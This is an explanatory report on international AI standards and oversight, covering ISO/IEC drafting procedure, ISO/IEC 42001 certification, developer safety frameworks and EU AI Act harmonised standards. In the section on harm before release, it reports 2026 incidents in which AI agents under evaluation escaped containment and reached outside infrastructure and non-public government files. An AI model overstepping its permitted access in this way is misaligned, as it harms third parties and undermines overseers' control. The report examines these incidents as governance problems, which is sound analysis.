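# International standards and independent oversight for frontier AI development

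## What standards and oversight do, and why frontier AI is a hard case

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of general capability. A standard is a written specification, agreed through a recognised process, for judging a product, a process or an organisation. Oversight of a developer is independent when people outside the company check what it does and the company cannot control their conclusions. In early December 2026, committees of engineers, the European Commission, national governments, the United Nations, specialist testing groups and the developers themselves all have some part in setting standards or overseeing developers. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, a trade-press article from late November, they have yet to settle how to divide the work, who has the power to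 enforce anything, and which countries get a say.

### Writing a rule, checking conduct, attaching a consequence

A speed limit needs someone to choose the number, someone to measure drivers' speeds and someone who can issue fines. In *Critical Reflections on Regulation*, the legal scholar Julia Black (2002) describes these functions in general terms, drawing on cybernetics, the study of control systems. Control in this sense is the ability to keep a system within a preferred subset of its possible states. It requires setting a standard, gathering information and modifying behaviour, whether the controller is a thermostat or a tax office, and there is no control if any of the three is missing.

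Black considers a scheme with a part missing to be ineffective regulation, rather than no regulation at all. She also warns against looking only at standard-setting, which fits AI well because a published rule is easier to notice than the absence of an inspector. Standards bodies can specify how an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself, such as running code or using websites) must prove its identity and what records it must leave. As Biometric Update points out, they cannot decide who has to comply, who inspects, or what the penalties are. Governments make those decisions. Similarly, an outside tester who finds that a model is dangerous cannot stop its release unless somebody has granted the tester that power.

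A single organisation can also write the rule, run the test and decide what happens next. AI developers do this under their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches them. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Some of those policies contain firm commitments, but a company can revise its rule in the same week that a model breaks it.

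### Kinds of standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write many of the world's technical standards together, define a standard narrowly as a document agreed by consensus, approved by a recognised body, and available for repeated use. Some political scientists extend the term to any rule from an expert body that fixes the quality of a product or practice. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025), a study based on interviews with 50 standards experts, uses the narrow definition, so it excludes a good deal of guidance from industry groups that often works like a standard in practice.

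Within the narrow sense there are several kinds, and they do very different amounts of work.

- **Vocabulary.** These documents fix what words mean. ISO/IEC 22989, for example, defines basic AI terms.
- **Test method.** These describe how to measure something, so that two laboratories can compare results. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 covers the testing of AI systems, including how to plan and document the tests.
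- **Management system.** These concern the organisation. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assign roles, run risk processes and keep improving them.
- **Performance limit.** These state a level that the product must reach or must not exceed, such as the accuracy below which a diagnostic device is unsafe to use.

AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*, a British guide, groups test methods with performance requirements, and also lists standards for units of measurement and for making systems work together. For frontier AI, distinguishing test methods from limits is useful because a method for measuring a dangerous ability does not set how much of that ability is acceptable. No common limit exists, so a company could run an exemplary management system, test its models by an agreed method, and still release a model with any level of dangerous ability.

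Developers set their own risk limits, and these vary. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers* describes how this variety has helped experimentation but made it hard to compare developers or see the overall risk. Setting a common limit is difficult, partly for technical reasons and partly because it requires a judgement about how much risk people should bear, which standards committees have little practice in making. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees gave an example from discrimination law. American practice treats a group's selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as a possible sign of discrimination, but the interviewee said a standard built on that rule would be illegal to apply in the United Kingdom.

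### Evaluation, audit, certification and verification

People use these words loosely, and a company can gain a lot from that. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary standard, defines most of the distinctions between them.

An evaluation tests a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves, and it can end in a finding without a verdict. An audit is an independent examination of whether a company's practices and claims meet stated criteria, and ISO/IEC add that the criteria must be specified beforehand. Auditors therefore cannot audit a developer against a rule that does not exist, and a vague rule is not much better. The US telecommunications agency NTIA says that under-developed standards make audits less useful and leave companies unsure how to comply.

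Certification is a third party's attestation that a standard is met. Accreditation is official recognition that the certifier is competent. A certificate gives assurance, but ISO/IEC note that it is not by itself a legal guarantee, and the issuer can suspend or withdraw it. Verification has two meanings. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, it means confirming from objective evidence that a claim about something in the past is true. In diplomacy, and in debates about frontier AI treaties, it means checking whether a state or the developers under its authority are keeping an international agreement.

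Who does the checking also matters. ISO/IEC call it first-party when the provider checks itself, second-party when the checker has a user's interest in the product, and third-party when the checker is independent of the provider and has no such interest. A consultant who works on the developer's behalf and under its control counts as a first party. Regulators who protect consumers are among the examples of second parties. ISO/IEC also distinguish independence, which is freedom from another's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An evaluator might be free of a developer's control but not be impartial, because it hopes the developer will hire it again.

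### One requirement from start to finish

Take the rule that a developer must test a model for serious cyberattack ability before release.

Several bodies could write such a standard, and some have written something close. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary code gives those providers one way to comply. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists cyber offence among the four risks that need particular attention under the code. Signatories must develop scenarios of how each risk they identify could lead to harm. OpenAI has its own version, with thresholds called High and Critical. In September 2026, 22 leaders called for mandatory testing before deployment, though neither the United States nor China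 signed.

Whoever writes the rule has to decide how much ability counts as "serious" and whether to test the model alone or with the tools and safeguards that customers will get. In a November 2026 paper described by Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues for rating the model as the developer will deploy it, and again after updates or after a safeguard fails.

Checks on a frontier model can have several layers. The developer can run an evaluation itself, and an outside evaluator with enough access can repeat it. An auditor can check whether the company ran the tests it promised, on the right version of the model, and whether the results reached the people who decided on release. A certifier could attest that the testing process meets a standard, if a detailed enough one existed, and an accreditation body could vouch for the certifier. An auditor may find no fault with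 the paperwork even when the test itself was too easy to reveal anything.

Failing to test a model and getting a bad test result have different consequences. If a developer fails to test, a regulator could fine it or block the release, a certifier could withdraw a certificate, and a customer could refuse to buy. If the developer tests diligently and discovers that the model is very good at cyberattacks, it has obeyed the rule. It can then publish the finding and release the model on the same day, unless another rule restricts release after a bad result.

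### Capabilities change faster than rules

Roberts and Ziosi report that ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, says that AI capabilities shift significantly every few months and treats this speed as the principal challenge of setting standards for AI. A committee that starts on a cyber test today may finish it several model generations too late. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees also doubted that a certificate for a constantly changing language model would keep its value for long, and thought it might make more sense to certify the organisation.

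Shorter procedures for writing standards exist, but Roberts and Ziosi find them still slow relative to AI development and see a danger that lighter scrutiny lets companies capture the result. Standards also rest on consensus, which is often missing for frontier AI, and no procedure can fix that. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, observe that most AI risk-management standards predate frontier systems and address narrow AI, meaning systems built for a single task. They find no stable scientific consensus on the newer systems. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre likewise describes safety benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems on which cyber testing would rely, as still in development.

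Roberts and Ziosi would therefore give standards bodies the "trailing-edge" issues, where practice has matured, and leave "leading-edge" test specifications to quicker institutions such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes. Another option is to state a goal and leave the method open. A UK government paper comparing goals with precise rules explains that goals usually adapt better to change, while rules give companies more certainty and leave regulators less discretion. A goal such as "keep cyber risk acceptable" will still apply to any new model, but it lets the developer decide what is acceptable and gives an auditor very little to measure.

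### The developer holds most of the evidence

Regulators in every industry know less than the firms they regulate. They can usually narrow the gap by buying a product and testing it, but they can't buy an unreleased AI model. The developer has the model, the training records, the internal test results and the logs of its agents' actions, and outsiders see only what it chooses or is required to show them. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Frontier AI Governance* adds that frontier capabilities are often unprecedented, so past products offer little guide to the risk. Governments therefore have a strong reason to want to see what happens during development.

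The company that holds the evidence also has the most to lose from an unwelcome finding. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reviews work by the governance researcher Jonas Schuett, who argues that the high cost of pausing development creates strong incentives for superficial compliance. He proposes an audit function inside the company, which may help the board but does little for outsiders.

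Full disclosure by developers would help a good deal, but it would not give anyone all the relevant knowledge. Black describes complex problems for which no single actor has all the knowledge required, and frontier AI looks like one of them. Some properties of a model may appear only after deployment, when it interacts with users and software that its developer never tested it with. A hospital or an electricity company may understand the consequences of a cyberattack far better than the developer whose model made it possible.

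### Harm can come before there is a product

Many product rules take effect at the point of sale, but in 2026 several AI systems caused trouble well before then. OpenAI disclosed that during an evaluation in July its agents escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. A government review found that it had not accessed sensitive personal data. Anthropic reported that systems under evaluation had reached third-party systems after a configuration error gave them internet access. Biometric Update notes that all of these incidents happened during testing, before the systems reached customers.

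In every one of these cases, a developer could have fully complied with the rule about testing before release. Worse, a duty to test for dangerous abilities requires the developer to create a situation in which those abilities might escape containment. The risk depended on the agents' credentials, tools and network access as well as on the model, so a rule that covers development has to cover test conditions too. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) partly addresses this, because its signatories accept that model evaluations belong to the entire life of a model. This extends the period under scrutiny but also worsens the shortage of outside evidence, since fewer people outside the company know that a model exists at earlier stages of development.

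### What transparent oversight requires

Oversight is transparent when outsiders can see the rule, the evidence, the decision and the reasons for it. For the cyber test, they would need to see the threshold, the results with enough of the method to judge them, the decision to release or hold back the model, and an explanation of how the results led to that decision.

Companies find it easiest to leave out the reasoning behind their safety decisions. Developers publish triggers, such as OpenAI's High and Critical levels, but *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that they should also reveal how they decide what to do about a warning sign. Otherwise governments and other companies will first learn this in the middle of a crisis. Two developers with identical thresholds might respond to the same result in opposite ways, and outsiders could not have predicted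 either response.

Governments can fall short in the same way. In June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Questions remained about the evidence behind the order and how anyone could have reviewed it.

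Full publication is sometimes unwise, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers would help attackers. Fusco would have evaluators keep such findings confidential and disclose their own conflicts of interest. That seems a reasonable compromise as long as a body outside the company sees all the evidence and publishes its decision with reasons. Even then, a developer can be open about a decision without being accountable for it. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, borrowing from ISO, defines "accountable" as answerable for one's decisions and potentially sanctionable, and there may be nobody with the power to sanction the developer.

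The institutions that write standards are not especially open either. Roberts and Ziosi used interviews partly because, for many of these institutions, the public cannot find out which organisations proposed a standard or who helped draft it.

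## How ISO and IEC write AI standards, and what those standards require

The rules that drafters of international standards must follow are public. They appear in Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives, the procedural rulebook of both organisations (ISO/IEC, 2026). The latest edition came into force on 5 October 2026. *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026) describes this edition as one common set of rules, replacing the separate supplements that ISO, IEC and their joint technical committee used before.

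### From proposal to publication

The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, such as ANSI for the United States and BSI for the United Kingdom, and each country has one vote. On each committee, a country can be a participating member (P-member), which is expected to vote, or an observing member, which follows the work. Outside organisations can join as liaisons. The closest type of liaison can comment on drafts and propose new standards but cannot vote.

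| Stage | Document | Usual period for votes or comments | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of the P-members voting, with experts from at least five of them (four in small committees) |
| Preparatory | Working draft | None fixed | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee | Committee draft | 8 weeks, or up to 16 | Consensus of the P-members, as judged by the chair |
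| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Final draft | 6 weeks | Same as for enquiry |

A national body that wants a standard on, say, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) files a proposal, names a project leader and supplies a first draft or at least an outline. If the committee accepts the project, experts nominated by the member countries write a working draft. The whole committee then comments on a committee draft, and the drafters must respond to every comment. They may go through several drafts before the chair finds a consensus.

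ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection meets that description. Objectors have a right to be heard and can appeal, but they have no veto. If the chair is unsure whether there is consensus, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can be enough to send a revised draft forward.

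At the enquiry stage every national body can vote, including those outside the committee. A draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are negative, and this limit can be harder to meet than the two-thirds majority. For example, if all 45 P-members of a committee vote and nobody else does, a result of 33 to 12 fails even though 73% voted in favour. Abstentions don't count, so if 20 of the 45 abstain, seven votes against are enough to block the draft. Votes against count only if they come with technical comments.

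The final draft then goes to a yes-or-no vote, with no further technical changes allowed. A committee can skip this vote if the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes, and the chair can decide to skip the committee stage. Without these shortcuts, the voting and comment periods in the table add up to 38 weeks, not counting the time for drafting, meetings and handling comments. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months, although a committee can get one extension of up to a year. If the experts can't settle the technical issues in time, they can publish an intermediate document, called a Technical Specification, while they keep working towards a full standard.

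### The joint AI committee

ISO and IEC do most of their general AI work in a joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which first met in April 2018. ANSI runs its secretariat. In December 2020, ISO listed 6 published documents and 22 in development. By October 2023, the committee had 20 published documents and 39 active projects, according to its chair (Diab, 2023, *SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes*). ISO's June 2026 list has 43 published documents and 49 in development, counting amendments and revisions.

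Much of this catalogue concerns data quality, vocabulary and older kinds of machine learning. Some projects are closer to frontier AI, but they are at an early stage. In June 2026, a specification for red teaming and a standard on what to record when reporting AI incidents had only just entered the preparatory stage, and guidance on the risks of generative AI was at the committee stage. None of the titles suggests a limit on the capabilities a model may have.

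The committee is taking years to update even its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, to cover generative AI. In April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) moved the amendment to a 36-month timetable, with publication due in October 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT appeared. The draft had completed its enquiry voting period by June 2026.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks of an organisation

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, took a similar amount of time. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the committee set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019 and approved the project plan a year later. The standard came out about three years after that, in December 2023, and about two of those years came before ChatGPT's release.

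The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records with which an organisation governs its AI work. Its first three clauses cover scope, references and definitions, and the other seven contain the requirements:

- **Context (clause 4).** The organisation works out which laws, stakeholders and uses of AI matter to it, and decides which of its activities the management system covers.
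- **Leadership (clause 5).** Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
- **Planning (clause 6).** The organisation sets objectives, assesses its AI risks and their impacts, and plans what to do about them.
- **Support (clause 7).** It provides resources and competent staff, and keeps its documents under control.
- **Operation (clause 8).** It carries out the plans and repeats the assessments when needed.
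- **Performance evaluation (clause 9).** It monitors results, runs internal audits and has management review them.
- **Improvement (clause 10).** It corrects failures and keeps improving the system.

Annex A adds 38 controls under nine objectives, according to HackerNoon's *Global AI Compliance Begins With ISO 42001*. The objectives cover AI policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use of AI, and relations with third parties. Under one control, the organisation defines roles and responsibilities, and under another, it gives people a way to report concerns.

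Organisations don't have to apply all 38 controls. They write a Statement of Applicability that lists the ones they use and justifies leaving out the rest. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Explained*, a guide from the certified data company Snowflake, compares this with ISO 27001, the widely used information security standard, which works the same way. A company that already has an ISO 27001 system can reuse much of its process for audits and management reviews.

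Two further documents help with the assessments. ISO/IEC 23894, based on the general risk standard ISO 31000, gives guidance on identifying and analysing AI risks, comparing them with the organisation's criteria, and treating them. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals and society, including through foreseeable misuse. Because both are advisory, a certifier would normally certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001 and treat these two as aids.

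### How certification works

A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, sets out a two-stage audit. Auditors first check whether the documents and the organisation are ready, and then whether staff follow the system in practice. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. The certification body may not sell the company advice on building the system it will audit.

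ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for certifiers that work with 42001. They must have auditors who understand both AI and auditing, and must allow enough time to audit the organisation's AI activities. An accreditation body can then check a certifier against both documents. This should keep out firms that can inspect paperwork but have never examined how developers train or test models. The certifier still audits the management system rather than evaluating the models. SC 42 has a separate draft, ISO/IEC 42007, on designing schemes to assess AI systems themselves.

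### A dangerous capability under ISO/IEC 42001

A frontier developer with a 42001 certificate might test a new model and find that it could guide someone with little training through several steps of making a dangerous pathogen.

If the management system works, the developer has already specified who receives such a result and who decides what to do about it. Staff compare the result with the company's risk criteria, consider who could be harmed, choose safeguards such as filters or restricted access, and record what they did. An evaluator who thinks a manager is hiding the result has a channel for reporting that. Later, an internal auditor, and perhaps the certifier, can sample the records and ask about any missing steps.

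However, each company sets its own criteria. One developer might withhold any model that gives a novice meaningful help with a pathogen, while another might withhold a model only if it can take a novice all the way to a finished weapon. The same test result could lead the first to withhold its model and the second to release it, and both could keep their certificates. The auditor can object if the second company ignored its own criterion or never justified it, but has no common limit to apply. The company could also relax the criterion later if it follows its own process for doing so.

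Another gap arises because developers can choose the scope of their certification. A developer could seek certification for its commercial products and leave out unreleased research models. Several of the incidents of 2026 happened during testing, so a certificate with that scope would not have covered them. Anyone relying on a certificate should check its scope first.

The certificate still has some value, because a developer that can say who decides on a dangerous test result is in a better position than one that can't. But it's hard to find out how much 42001 improves decisions, partly because there seems to be no public data on which organisations adopt which standards. Roberts and Ziosi found none, though they cite Anthropic and Infosys as companies starting to use 42001.

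### Company frameworks compared with risk standards

Developers' own safety frameworks do contain thresholds, so they might be combined with the discipline of the ISO documents. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) examines how well the two fit together by comparing the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and several safety standards, including one for medical devices. It leaves out ISO/IEC 42001 to concentrate on risk management.

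The biggest gap identified in the paper is between a test result and a statement about risk. Many of the standards define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The companies' frameworks mostly describe capabilities that trigger safeguards, without explaining what likelihood or severity of harm they correspond to. This makes it unclear whether two tiers in one company's framework, say for biology and for automated AI research, represent the same level of risk. The paper contrasts this with aviation, where the accepted rate of catastrophic failures is below one per billion flight hours, or roughly one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft.

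The frameworks also tend to start from a fixed list of dangers, while the standards describe a process for finding dangers that nobody has listed yet. Microsoft's framework is one of the few that clearly separate the risk before safeguards from the risk after them. The separation is useful because deciding to add a filter doesn't settle whether the filtered model is safe enough to release.

The companies are ahead on other points. Some use early tests that need few resources to decide when a model needs a deeper evaluation, and some provide for incident reporting or outside testing. General risk standards rarely include these measures. Meta's framework ties its thresholds directly to decisions to release the model, not release it, or stop development.

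Ziosi and colleagues conclude that future standards should combine the two approaches. Their comparison covers published documents, so a company may have better reasons for its thresholds than it publishes, or may follow its framework less closely than the text suggests. Such a standard would make companies explain their thresholds, which would help auditors. But companies could explain very different thresholds equally well, and someone would still have to choose between them.

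### What 50 standards experts told the Oxford researchers

Roberts and Ziosi asked whether formal standards bodies are the right place for such work. They interviewed people who write standards, people in competing institutions such as industry consortia, and people in government and business who use the results. They chose this mix because standards-makers have an interest in finding problems for their own institution to solve. They used fairness in large language models as the common subject of the interviews.

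The interviewees generally respected the formal standards bodies for their procedures and reputation, and expected them to have some role. They were less sure that anyone would use the standards. Companies already face many overlapping documents from consortia and government institutes, and several participants described feeling overwhelmed. In some industries a dominant buyer can force its suppliers to get certified, but the customers of general-purpose AI are spread across the economy and few have that power.

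Some participants blamed wider participation for part of the committees' slowness. People who joined late, or could attend only some meetings, reopened questions the others had almost settled. Admitting more people to a committee that is too closed can therefore make it slower.

Roberts and Ziosi advise giving settled issues to formal bodies and new ones to faster partners, partly because a standard can include only so much detail about testing an advanced model. A standard for a shipping container can give the dimensions and strength needed to build and test one. They argue that a standard for an advanced model can describe a sound testing process, but somebody else must supply the detailed tests and replace them as models change. They still see a role for formal bodies because companies can sell AI models without agreeing on safety, so they need outside pressure, which bodies with links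 to governments can help provide. Roberts and Ziosi considered letting newer organisations take over completely, as happened with internet standards, but companies had to agree on those for their networks to connect.

The authors say they didn't design the fairness case study to be representative, so its findings may not all apply to pathogens and cyberattacks. The problem of values may be smaller for the worst dangers, because countries disagree more about what counts as fair treatment than about whether an engineered pandemic would be bad. They would still have to agree on how small the chance of one must be. The problem of speed is probably worse, since tests for dangerous capabilities are newer and less accessible to outsiders than tests for bias.

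### Faster forums and what they add

Two of the alternatives are established bodies. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has concentrated on AI in communication networks and on uses such as health. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has a standard on dealing with algorithmic bias and is developing criteria for evaluating large language models. Both have formal procedures, so they widen the range of standards but do little to speed up the process.

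Industry groups and government institutes can move faster than ISO and IEC. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, publishes technical reports on safety practice. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, builds benchmarks that testers could use when following a process described in an ISO standard. Several governments have set up AI safety and security institutes, which also develop evaluation methods and have public funding and duties.

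The newest of these efforts is the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, launched in June. Appia plans to turn international standards and other frameworks into specific criteria that an assessor can check. Its work will include requirements and guidance, as well as help for assessors testing against them. Companies are supposed to be able to reuse evidence from others in their supply chain. If a model developer has shown that it meets the relevant criteria, a company building a medical assistant on that model could reuse the evidence and assess only what it added. This would save a lot of duplicate work, but the company would also inherit any mistake in the developer's evidence.

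Appia's 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with industrial companies, an insurance firm and businesses that assess AI systems. Anthropic and Meta were not among them. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents Appia as a way to make safety practices work across organisations and countries. OpenAI also says it now takes part in SC 42, whereas Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees in 2025 described the company as largely absent from standards-making. Nemko Digital, another founding member, stresses that meeting Appia's criteria doesn't automatically mean complying with any law.

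### Can fast bodies be legitimate?

An obvious objection to Roberts and Ziosi's advice is that these faster groups have no mandate to make rules for everyone else. Formal standards have a special status in world trade law, and the World Trade Organization judges whether a standard is international by principles that include openness, impartiality and consensus. ISO and IEC give each country a vote, require reasons for objections and provide for appeals. Appia's members write its specifications in working groups that any member can join. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), another Linux Foundation project, manages software for AI agents and is even more restrictive. AAIF says its technical committee has one representative from each of its eight top-tier members. That may be a good way to manage software, but the public has little reason to accept safety limits written this way.

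Giving the fast bodies control over only the technical details, as Roberts and Ziosi might propose in reply, could still let those bodies decide the result. A model that fails to break into a network in one attempt might succeed in a hundred, or with better tools or an expert's help, so whoever sets those conditions has a large say in which models look dangerous. There is also some tension in Roberts and Ziosi's advice, because they worry about corporate capture of the formal bodies' own fast-track procedures, yet companies run several of the partners they recommend.

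The formal process is less representative than its voting rules suggest. Some interviewees said that large technology companies place experts on several national committees at once, which lets them influence more than one country's vote. Even a standard that everyone accepts doesn't protect people from models released while the committee was writing it.

The advice seems right for test methods but wrong for limits on acceptable danger. If a consortium publishes a poor method, other researchers can repeat the test, expose the weakness and propose a better method, and a fast body can correct it within months. Repeating an experiment cannot correct a limit, so choosing one requires a body that answers to the people at risk. Neither Appia nor SC 42 fits that description very well.

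Even for methods, the fast bodies and the formal ones need regular contact, so that a specification that has proved useful can then gain wider scrutiny. ISO and IEC procedures already allow an outside organisation to submit its own specification for approval, and a close liaison such as MLCommons to propose a new standard. But the list of SC 42 liaisons that ISO published in June 2026 included neither the Frontier Model Forum nor any government AI safety institute.

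## European standards with legal effect and the code for general-purpose models

ISO and IEC standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. European standards are voluntary too, but the European Union can make it easier for companies that follow them to show that they obey the law. The EU's 2024 AI Act relies on this arrangement for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 40 also allows it for general-purpose AI models, the category that includes frontier models. By October 2026, however, the European Commission had not requested standards for those models, and their developers were using a code of practice instead.

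### How a standard gains legal effect

The European Commission first sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, listing the legal requirements that the standards should cover. For AI, the two bodies set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021 to draft the standards. Its experts join through their national standards bodies. The Commission says its officials attend JTC 21's meetings as "European Counsellors" and try to spot problems early, but take no part in the drafting.

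Once a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry, in which the national bodies comment and vote. The national bodies normally vote again on the final text, in the "formal vote". Large countries have more weight in these votes than small ones, whereas ISO gives each country one vote. If the text passes, CEN and CENELEC publish it as a European standard (an "EN"), and the national bodies must adopt it in place of any conflicting standard of their own.

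A newly published EN has no special status under the AI Act. The Commission first reviews whether it accurately reflects the law. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that, if the review is positive, it adopts a decision to publish a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The standard is then a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity. This means the authorities must accept that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

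A company that sells CV-screening software needs a quality management system under Article 17 of the Act. If it follows a harmonised standard on quality management, it can show an inspector its records, and an inspector who finds the system inadequate has to prove it. Without the standard, the company would have to argue from the wording of the law that its system is good enough. This presumption of compliance applies only to the requirements the standard covers, which an annex to the standard matches to articles of the Act, so a company with faultless quality management could still break the law by training its software on biased data.

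Some of JTC 21's documents never gain this effect. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes one that explains how the standards fit together, contains no requirements and will not lead to a presumption of conformity.

The Commission prefers international standards where it can use them, and agreements between the European and international bodies allow CEN to adopt an ISO standard whole. It decided against this for ISO/IEC 42001 because the standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality management system required by the Act. Under Article 17, that system has to make sure the company complies with the Act, whereas 42001 lets a company set its own objectives.

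### Common specifications

If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline or produce something inadequate, Article 41 lets the Commission write technical rules itself, called common specifications. These also give a presumption of conformity. A company that doesn't follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent, so they are harder to ignore than a standard.

JTC 21 has missed its deadlines, so the Commission seems to have a good case for using this power. However, according to a recital (an explanatory passage) in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024), if a standard is late because it is technically complex, the Commission should take that into account before considering common specifications. The Commission would also need people who can write the rules, and many of them are presumably already in JTC 21.

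The Commission cannot quickly fall back on common specifications for frontier models either. Article 41, as adopted in 2024, allows them only after the Commission has requested a standard, and it has not requested one for general-purpose models.

### Two missed deadlines and a skipped vote

The Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, more than a year before the Act appeared in the Official Journal. Its request covered ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the first deadline was April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed it, then missed the August 2025 deadline that the Commission set in a revised request.

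Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, a group that works on AI standards, attributes the delay to a tight schedule, limited resources, a very large committee and a request for standards in areas that had no settled practice. Harmonised standards are often late in other industries too. Smith notes that one cement standard has been under revision for more than a decade. Until 2025, makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity duties, so nearly all of them had to plan on paying for an outside assessment instead of assessing their own products.

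In October 2025, the technical boards that supervise the committees of CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their work, aiming to deliver the key standards by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the measures as exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then give final comments on each draft before the public enquiry. If the enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standard without a formal vote.

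The most questionable part of this plan is how it handles comments. ISO and IEC skip the final vote only for drafts that need no technical changes, but under the European package, JTC 21 addresses comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, which it starts preparing after publishing the first. An expert could therefore point out a serious mistake during the enquiry and still find it in the published text. The Commission's review might catch the mistake, but the Commission checks the standard against the law, and a standard can meet the law's requirements with a poor test method.

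Many committee members were unhappy. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated debates among the hundreds of experts involved over working methods, participation rules and governance. He sees a tension between meeting the law's deadlines and producing sound standards with broad support. CEN and CENELEC replied to such worries that every draft would still return to its working group and that the enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. That protects the right to comment, but a comment is worth less if the drafters can leave it for a later edition. The European Ombudsman has also raised the openness of the process with the Commission, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

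### The first harmonised standard

JTC 21 finished one standard in 2026, EN 18286 on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it a harmonised standard at the end of July, but it had no legal effect then because the Commission had not yet cited it. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says the citation was expected later in the year.

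The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission did so on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and that a provider that follows EN 18286 is now presumed to conform with Article 17. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October. European Parliament Research found that the other standards in the request were still under development that month.

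EN 18286 covers how a provider governs its AI work, controls a system throughout its life cycle and keeps documentation. This is useful to a company that sells AI for hiring or for running a power grid. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it doesn't settle whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release. A frontier developer might need the standard if it sold its own high-risk application. If another company builds a hiring tool on the developer's model, that company normally has the high-risk duties.

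### The postponement

Companies selling high-risk systems were due to start complying in August 2026, with an extra year for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. By then they would have had one published standard and no harmonised ones. In July 2026 the EU changed the dates through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. A recital in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) lists late standards and delays in setting up national authorities among the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

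The duties for most high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. If JTC 21 is late again, companies will have to comply without the missing standards or hope for another change in the law.

The delay also has a permanent effect. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launches a system in 2027 can therefore escape duties that would have applied to it under the old timetable, and the escape could last for as long as it leaves the design mostly alone. (Systems intended for public authorities have separate rules.)

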